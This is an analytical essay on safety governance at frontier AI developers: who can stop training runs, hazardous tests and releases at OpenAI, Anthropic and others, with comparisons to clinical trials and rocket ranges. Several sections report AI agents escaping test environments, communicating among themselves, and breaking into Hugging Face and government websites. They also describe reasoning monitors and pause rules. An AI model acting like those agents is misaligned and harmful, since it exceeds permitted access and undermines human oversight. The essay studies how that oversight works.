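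*Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) argues that a risk committee can be valuable without lowering a bank's risk, and finds that creating one does not lower it on average. Banks earn money by taking risks, so a good committee may help them choose better risks. This argument applies much less to a rocket range, where nobody profits from debris landing on a town. The finding for banks is therefore only weak evidence that a range safety officer achieves nothing.

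*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, argues that chief risk officers encouraged banks to hold more new and complex derivatives. Banks' holdings of these soared after many of them had appointed such officers. Risk experts had won their place in senior management by promising to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", the profit earned for a given amount of risk, and derivatives looked like a good way to do it. Woods wanted safety staff to make themselves useful to managers, but the banks' experience suggests that they can go too far and adopt the operator's goals.

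### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

Some clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who can recommend stopping the trial while it is running. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new treatment, so they cannot see whether it is doing harm. The committee reviews the results by treatment group during the trial and advises the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, or the researchers in charge. Trials have used such committees since at least the early 1960s, according to the Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors*, and in 1967 advisers to the National Institutes of Health recommended a formal version.

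A trial of chemotherapy for bowel cancer that had spread within the abdomen shows how an independent monitoring committee works. The trial's published plan, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, provides for a surgeon, a cancer specialist and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor, to review the data after 80, 160 and 240 patients have finished treatment. The trial ends at the first review if fewer than half the patients in the chemotherapy group have had complete surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the other group. Otherwise the committee gives advice, and the trial's steering committee decides. But the steering committee must send the advice to the ethics committee and report any part it does not follow. Managers at British nuclear sites face similar pressure when they must answer their internal regulator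 in writing.

The best count of what happens at interim trial reviews is in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*. It covers 586 trials that reported examining their data before the trial ended, though not all of them had a monitoring committee.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran to the planned end or beyond | 457 | 78% |
| Stopped early because the treatment was working | 53 | 9% |
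| Stopped early because of harm | 22 | 4% |
| Stopped because a useful result had become unlikely | 28 | 5% |
| Stopped early for other reasons | 26 | 4% |

Only about one trial in 27 was stopped for harm. In another 46 trials, reviewers recommended changes to protect participants, or researchers made them, such as excluding patients for whom the treatment might be dangerous. A body that can change the conditions of a test may do more good by changing them than by ending the test.

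How often sponsors follow a recommendation to stop is much less clear. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* covered 52 trials that ended because they were unlikely to show a benefit. In 30 of them, the investigators stopped on the committee's advice. The committee made the decision in three, the sponsor in three and an executive committee in one, and the reports on the other 15 did not include this information. Advice was therefore often enough to stop a trial, but the survey would not include a trial whose sponsor rejected the advice and carried on, so its figures cannot be used to calculate how often sponsors comply.

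The clinical evidence shows that researchers can work with an outside committee that sometimes ends their trials, but not how many patients these committees save. Measuring that would require comparing similar trials with and without a committee, which is difficult because sponsors are more likely to appoint one when a trial is dangerous.

### How an extra checker can reduce safety

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear weapons accidents, argued in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding people to protect a dangerous facility can make it less safe. He gave three reasons. The additional people may cause a failure themselves, as when a new guard turns out to be a thief. People may work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. And managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

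The second effect can be quantified. A careful engineer working alone might miss 10% of faults. The table shows what share still gets through when a safety authority checks the same work.

| Situation | Engineer misses | Authority misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay careful | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Only the engineer relaxes | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Both relax | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Both stay careful, but neither can see 5% of faults | 10% | 10% | 5.3% |

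If the engineer and the authority both relax a lot, they can let through more faults than the careful engineer would have alone. When both are equally careless, the second check still helps as long as each misses less than about 32% of the faults. If only the engineer relaxes, and misses 40%, the second check helps as long as the authority misses less than 25%.

The last row assumes that neither checker relaxes, but that both rely on the same information. Multiplying 10% by 10% is correct only if the two checkers make their mistakes independently. For example, another auditor reading the false certificates from Bradken's foundry would have achieved almost nothing.

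There is some evidence that people become less careful when someone else is responsible for safety. Pernell suggested in an article from the University of Toronto that appointing a chief risk officer led other managers to believe somebody else was handling risk, which gave them less reason to police their own behaviour. Nobody measured how much less careful they became, so the 40% in the table is only an illustration.

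People can also become more careful when someone checks their work. The US Air Force's software developers did, and so, by one test director's account, did the weapons laboratories in Nevada. Whether this happens probably depends on what the authority does with bad work. An engineer whose plan comes back with objections, in front of colleagues and weeks before a deadline, has good reason to get the next one right. If the authority quietly fixes the faults instead, the engineer learns to rely on it to do so.

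An effective authority may become less effective over time. In Leveson's simulation of NASA's technical authority, the authority's influence usually declined after a long period of success.

### The price of needless stops

An authority that catches dangerous tests will also stop some safe ones. In the earlier example, a test was worth $1 million and could cause $5 billion of harm. The table shows the results for 1,000 such proposed tests if the authority blocks 90% of those that would end in disaster and 5% of the others.

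| Chance of disaster per test | Harm avoided | Value of safe tests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.5 billion | $50 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $45 million | $50 million |

At the higher risk, the authority blocks about 55 safe tests for every disaster it prevents, but is still easily worth having. At the lower risk, it does slightly more harm than good, even excluding salaries. If a needless stop only delays a test, at a cost of a tenth of the test's value, the losses in the last column fall to $5 million and the authority is worthwhile at both risk levels. An authority therefore costs much less if it can quickly reconsider a refusal, at least when the operator can use the time to answer the objection.

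More frequent checks also create more false alarms. If a new drug is no different from the old one, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a difference. If a committee applies the same threshold at five evenly spaced reviews, the chance rises to about 14%. Before the trial begins, statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds for the early reviews.

Stopping a trial can also be risky. If researchers end it early because a drug seems to work, they may never learn about harms that take longer to appear. I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009) reported that members of monitoring boards had, until recently, limited information about the downsides of stopping too soon. Goodman, an expert quoted in the article, replied that publishing results earlier can help other patients, and that researchers can look for later harms in follow-up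 studies. Some early HIV trials brought marked benefits by stopping ahead of schedule.

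## Who decides on training, testing and release inside AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make three potentially dangerous decisions about each model: whether to start or continue training it, whether to run a hazardous test on it, and whether to release it. Public debate is mostly about release, but a model can do harm earlier, and a veto over releases would not prevent that. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

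Training carries a similar risk. In a late stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing software and gets a reward when it succeeds. It often runs code and uses other tools during these attempts, so someone may have to stop training partway, as with a rocket in flight.

At these companies, the research organisation and the executives above it are the test operator. Investors and customers judge them on how good the next model is and how soon it is released.

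### Releasing a model at OpenAI

Developers publish rules, usually called safety frameworks, that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

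At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then makes the decision. It also decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

The group therefore advises but has no veto. It is not managerially independent either, because leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final word within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster".

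The board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing OpenAI has to a separate safety authority with a veto. The committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments. The framework also lets the board reverse leadership's decisions. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company.

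The committee's weak point is likely to be information. It can demand reports from leadership, but its members are directors, not full-time safety analysts. NASA's outside safety panel had the same difficulty before the Challenger accident. The committee may also have little time. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* points out that OpenAI had a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model ready for release in under a month, though OpenAI then withheld it.

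Leadership also decides on exceptions to the framework and, after hearing the advisory group's recommendation, on changes to it. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but the people who want to release the model decide whether OpenAI has met them. The shuttle programme similarly controlled its own waivers.

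OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework requires the company to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. An auditor could later check the decision against this record.

### Safety teams under the research organisation

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organisation. They now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems, announced his departure at about the time of the move, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement.

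Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Woods makes the same argument for an involved safety organisation. A team that first sees a model after training can do little about how the company trained it.

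The people who judge whether a model is safe are now less independent, because they share a senior manager with the people who build it. This is close to "embedded", the weakest form of independence in the National Academies' grading of software checkers.

A second change is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the team, and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams hold these responsibilities. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams by April 2025, so the change may have been smaller than readers would assume from the headline.

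Somebody has to consider the risks together. A model with moderate skill at hacking and moderate skill at evading its monitors could be more dangerous than one would expect from either assessment alone. Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks. But the Safety Advisory Group still reviews every category before a release, and Jain supervises all three leaders. The shuttle programme had no office for hazards that involved several parts in combination.

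### Permission to train

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a review before training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour, and nobody can yet make a safety case for frontier training as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor.

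The guidelines call for evidence on three protections: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. They also call for a record of dissenting views and remaining risks. They do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a proposal that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Navy has a similar rule, which lets any of several offices hold a submarine in port.

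The Navy's arrangement works better when the offices have different bosses. Of OpenAI's three reviewers, two are research leaders, and the head of safety reports to the vice president of research and safety. A head of safety who vetoes a run may therefore be going against both their own boss and the chief research officer. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management.

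Under the guidelines, managers who own a training run should also be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and on how they respond to incidents. This gives them a personal reason to care about safety, but it could also give them a reason to play down incidents. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard agreed not to punish workers for mistakes they admitted because of this risk. The effect at OpenAI will depend largely on whether it marks managers down for having an incident or only for handling it badly.

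OpenAI said it had begun applying the guidelines and expected to revise them. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, the veto is only a claim until people outside the company can see who has refused a run and what happened next.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

On August 18, OpenAI announced a rule for stopping a run in progress, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and, where possible, its reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

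The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability, it covers all use with tools.

The rule rightly requires the teams to prove that nothing is wrong, whereas the shuttle's engineers had to prove that there was a problem. Range safety officers follow the same principle when they end a flight because the tracking data have become invalid.

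Pausing a training run also loses much less than blowing up a rocket, because the company can resume from a saved copy of the model. An hour's pause delays a 60-day run by less than 0.1%, and one false alarm a day, each causing an hour's pause, would add about 4%. The monitoring itself costs more, since OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

However, 30 minutes is a long time for a model that can hack. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, so up to an hour could pass before anyone has to pause the run. The research team also helps decide whether the alarm is false, and "expected to pause" is weaker than an automatic stop. The September guidelines go further, according to IT之家, and call for the run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

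### Permission for a hazardous test

Developers test for dangerous abilities partly by asking models to perform tasks that require them, such as breaking into a simulated company network. OpenAI now requires strict isolation and monitoring for such tests, and kept many of Astra's tests and training jobs on hold until they met the new standard. The August rules do not name a person outside the testing team who must approve a test, the role the Test Controller had in Nevada.

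OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board's committee, which leaves open whether the group sees every case. OpenAI says it also requires a test of Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before wider use inside the company.

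The table shows who holds each power at OpenAI.

| Decision | Who reviews it | Who can refuse or stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a frontier reinforcement learning run | Senior research managers, the head of safety and the chief scientist | Each of them, under the September guidelines |
| Continuing after a serious alarm | Safety, security and research teams on call | Those teams, which should pause unless the alarm is false |
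| Running a hazardous test | Staff who check security and monitoring | No separate approver named |
| Wider use of a model by employees | Staff who carry out the safety review | Leadership, with oversight by the board's committee |
| Releasing a model | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, the board's safety committee and the board |

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one executive formal responsibility for its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the 2025 version of the policy, this Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, together judged whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also had to approve relevant training decisions and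 report serious breaches of the policy to the board.

Because the two decided together, the officer could in principle block a release by withholding agreement. But the first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders with senior technical jobs, and Kaplan was chief science officer when appointed in 2024. A co-founder knows the models well and is harder to push aside than an ordinary safety manager, but also owns part of the company and has a personal interest in its success. The post therefore has high standing but little separation from the operator.

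The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors. It cannot itself stop a training run or a release. If the trustees thought that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was taking unacceptable risks, they could appoint directors who would overrule or replace him. This gives them strong power over the company's general direction, but it is a slow way to stop a model due for release the following week.

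Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits the new version with keeping the Responsible Scaling Officer and providing for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and its compliance with its own procedures. But Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own if necessary with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do, so the officer can no longer enforce the original promise.

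### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, corporate councils such as the AGI Safety Council were responsible for approving responses to dangerous capabilities. But Future of Life Institute reviewers could not tell which body, if any, could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, researchers, product staff and a mixed group of reviewers assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approved the model or asked for more work. The institute found that Meta's current framework gives the board no specific power over releases. Such a power might not change much, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and controls most shareholder votes.

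Microsoft's 2025 framework left the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. These executives don't run the teams building the models, so the decision is a little more separate from development than at most competitors. xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX, had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the institute found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, so outsiders cannot tell who should have objected to a decision.

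| Developer | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides on release | Who can overrule | Whom safety staff report to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety teams and Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board, and its safety committee by delaying a release | Vice president of research and safety |
| Anthropic | Internal teams, with some outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Board, a majority of which the Trust can choose | Little public detail |
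| Google DeepMind | Internal teams and councils | Councils or executives, with unclear final authority | Unclear | Little public detail |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Leadership team (2025 framework) | No specific board power | Little public detail |
| Microsoft | Internal evaluators | Executives responsible for AI governance (2025 framework) | Not specified | Little public detail |
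| xAI (SpaceX) | Internal staff | Not defined | Not defined | Little public detail |

### Two attempts to score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve developers with practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%.

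Governance scores were particularly uneven. The median was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 75%, so companies could improve a lot without any scientific breakthrough. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three others, including Microsoft, scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which checks whether controls work and reports to the board instead of to management.

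Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. They scored what companies had written down, so a company would score zero if it had a good risk officer but its framework did not mention one. A company could also score well for a risk officer who does little to reduce risk. American banks appointed risk officers to comply with the law, with no clear reduction in risk.

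The Future of Life Institute's index used a wider range of evidence, including companies' survey answers, up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, but seven outside experts awarded the grades. For governance and accountability, a category that also covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The index did not grade Microsoft.

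The institute's main recommendation on OpenAI's decision structure was to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would turn the group's advice into a veto, and nobody could correct the group if it refused too much unless the board's committee took on that job. For Google DeepMind, the institute recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

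The grades predate OpenAI's July reorganisation and the rules it introduced in August and September. Those changes gave OpenAI's head of safety a more formal say over training, but put that person under a boss who also runs research.

### What outside rules require

AI developers do not need approval from any American agency to release a frontier model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. According to a clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Developers can therefore release a model without the test, whereas a commercial rocket company needs the FAA's approval to launch.

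The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, is also voluntary but deals more directly with how companies organise themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on December 3 for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

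An outside auditor and a board committee would fill two of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. But none of these commitments gives the team, the auditor or the committee the power to stop a training run or a release. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit's value depends largely on what the auditor may see and whether it can publish its findings.

State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal use of models as well as releases. It also protects whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law requires companies to describe their internal governance but lets them design it, so a company can comply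 with a framework that leaves the decision to the chief executive.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require such audits. An auditor may find that a company ignored its own safety committee, but only after the fact.

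The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements for internal governance. Following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories have to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed with developing, using or releasing it. They can meet the code's standard on responsibilities by having a board committee or another independent body oversee risk, and by arranging for internal audit or an equivalent. They also need an executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product development.

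None of these laws and agreements requires a company to give anyone inside it a safety veto. The European code comes closest, because it separates the executive who monitors risk from those who build the models. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety could not be that executive, since the post combines the two jobs, but OpenAI could give the role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns European oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary but does not mention a power to refuse a release.

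The stronger power is outside the company, with the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, and its enforcement powers over such models began in August 2026. It has no power over whether a company in California starts its next training run.

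## How safety objections fared at AI developers

OpenAI's rules now let its board's safety committee delay a release and several senior managers refuse a training run. People have objected to tests and releases at AI developers since before those rules existed, and the outcomes of those objections are better evidence of who holds power than the rules are.

### A skipped approval, a failed dismissal and a rushed test

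OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of their most capable models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the test in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

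Nobody asked the joint board to approve the test, so there was no decision to overrule. Because Microsoft had the model and the users, it could start by itself. A laboratory in Nevada, by contrast, needed the Test Controller's permission even to lower a device into its hole. OpenAI's directors found out about Microsoft's test from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting, according to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman.

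On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors left the board.

People still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was a safety objection. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed him, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of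 development. But the directors' distrust was partly about safety reviews. According to Hagey, Altman had told them that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, and one director, Helen Toner, found that it had approved only one.

The directors had full legal authority and still lost, because the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere. A narrower veto might not fail the same way, since hundreds of employees are unlikely to resign because a committee has delayed a model by a month.

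The employees who objected to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 had no authority over it. The company's leadership decided on the release, and the model came out on schedule. Three employees told the Washington Post anonymously that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet the release date. According to Ayag's summary of the Post's report for the news site Rappler, one of them said that OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI ran every planned test but left no time to act on a bad result.

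In February 2026, the Midas Project, an outside group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. This was a possible violation of California law, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. According to a Fortune update, it had used the model's safety report to clarify wording in the framework that it considered ambiguous. OpenAI therefore decided what its own rule meant for a model it wanted to release, whereas in the Navy's submarine programme that decision belongs to the technical authority.

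### Eight weeks of warnings

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Staff had several chances to notice. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

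| Date | What staff noticed | Who dealt with it | What they decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Forbidden internet access and messages between agents | An internal team | Nothing that reached the leaders who later needed to know |
| June 27 | A security alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff | To let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | An outage that the agents had caused | The security team | To repair the damaged system, after which evaluations resumed |
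| July 19 | A security alert about unusual account activity | Security staff | To investigate, and then to start stopping the evaluations |

On June 27, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff considered halting the evaluation and decided that it was unnecessary. They evidently had the power to stop it, but they did not know what another team had seen a month earlier, so in Woods's terms they were involved but not informed.

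The restart in July was probably the better opportunity. The evaluations had already been interrupted, so keeping them off for another week would have added little disruption. But the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been communicating with each other, or what it meant. They treated the problem as a security fault, which the security team fixed. Outside reviewers, like those an Edwards test team must return to after a surprise, might have asked why the agents had caused an outage and whether anyone had seen them misbehave before.

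It is less clear what the team that saw the first signs in May could have done. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that staff had been unsure. In its published summary, OpenAI describes no role for the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee before July 19. The committee oversaw the review that followed, according to OpenAI (2026).

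OpenAI also found that its automatic monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It was using them on many training runs but had not switched them on for these evaluations. The warning would have come early enough to stop the agents, provided that whoever received it stopped the run. On June 27 an alert did reach the right people, but the run continued. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for pausing a run therefore matters at least as much as the additional monitoring.

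According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a United Nations scientific panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. The sequence of events supports that conclusion, because people missed the signs for almost eight weeks even though the models were mostly trying to pass a test and, as OpenAI's own monitors later showed, wrote down much of what they were doing.

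### The August pause

OpenAI's first stop came right after the discovery, when it paused its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also cut off access to the model that had done most of the damage.

On August 7, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. Earlier that week, technical staff had said that testing would also slow while the company improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones.

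Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The announcements do not name anyone who asked for the pause or opposed it. Researchers inside the company seem to have been worried. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said the researchers had found the problem to be more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. His account is second-hand, but it fits what OpenAI later published.

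Anthropic had found similar incidents but at first reached the opposite conclusion. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. Axios reported that the models had not technically escaped, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. On August 14, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. But by September 2 it had paused some training too, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

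Two AI developers with comparable problems made different decisions in the same week. Neither had a limit written in advance for the situation. At a rocket range, officers at two sites looking at the same flight path would apply a limit written months earlier. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the time, and most of the old text dated from when these risks were hypothetical.

Toner, whom the staff's revolt had forced off OpenAI's board in 2023, called the pause a good sign. Toner thinks developers should aim to give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the company's effort was sincere and that more researchers would have left without it.

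### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours later, the company stopped training its latest models. It said in a statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). It also expected to have to pause again.

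The government did not order the pause. At about the same time, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI stopped within hours of disclosing events that were already weeks old. Its review may have only just shown how serious they were, or the prospect of bad publicity may have made a pause more attractive. Either way, OpenAI set the condition for restarting and would decide for itself when that condition was met.

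Three days later OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was otherwise ready for release. This is the clearest case of a staff objection changing a decision. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour.

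Because researchers at OpenAI can only advise, the company's leaders must have accepted the objection, unless the board's committee stepped in. We know little about how hard it was to persuade them. The delay had a commercial cost, since OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day and would have been a good occasion for a new model. It also had a benefit, because AI executives were due to meet Trump on the same day, under pressure to show that they could control their models. Someone considering only the company's interests might also have withheld the model.

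### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research.

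This stop came earlier in development than OpenAI's. A company that pauses reinforcement learning already has a capable model that it must contain, whereas before pretraining the model does not yet exist. Waiting may also cost less, because the computers can do other work in the meantime.

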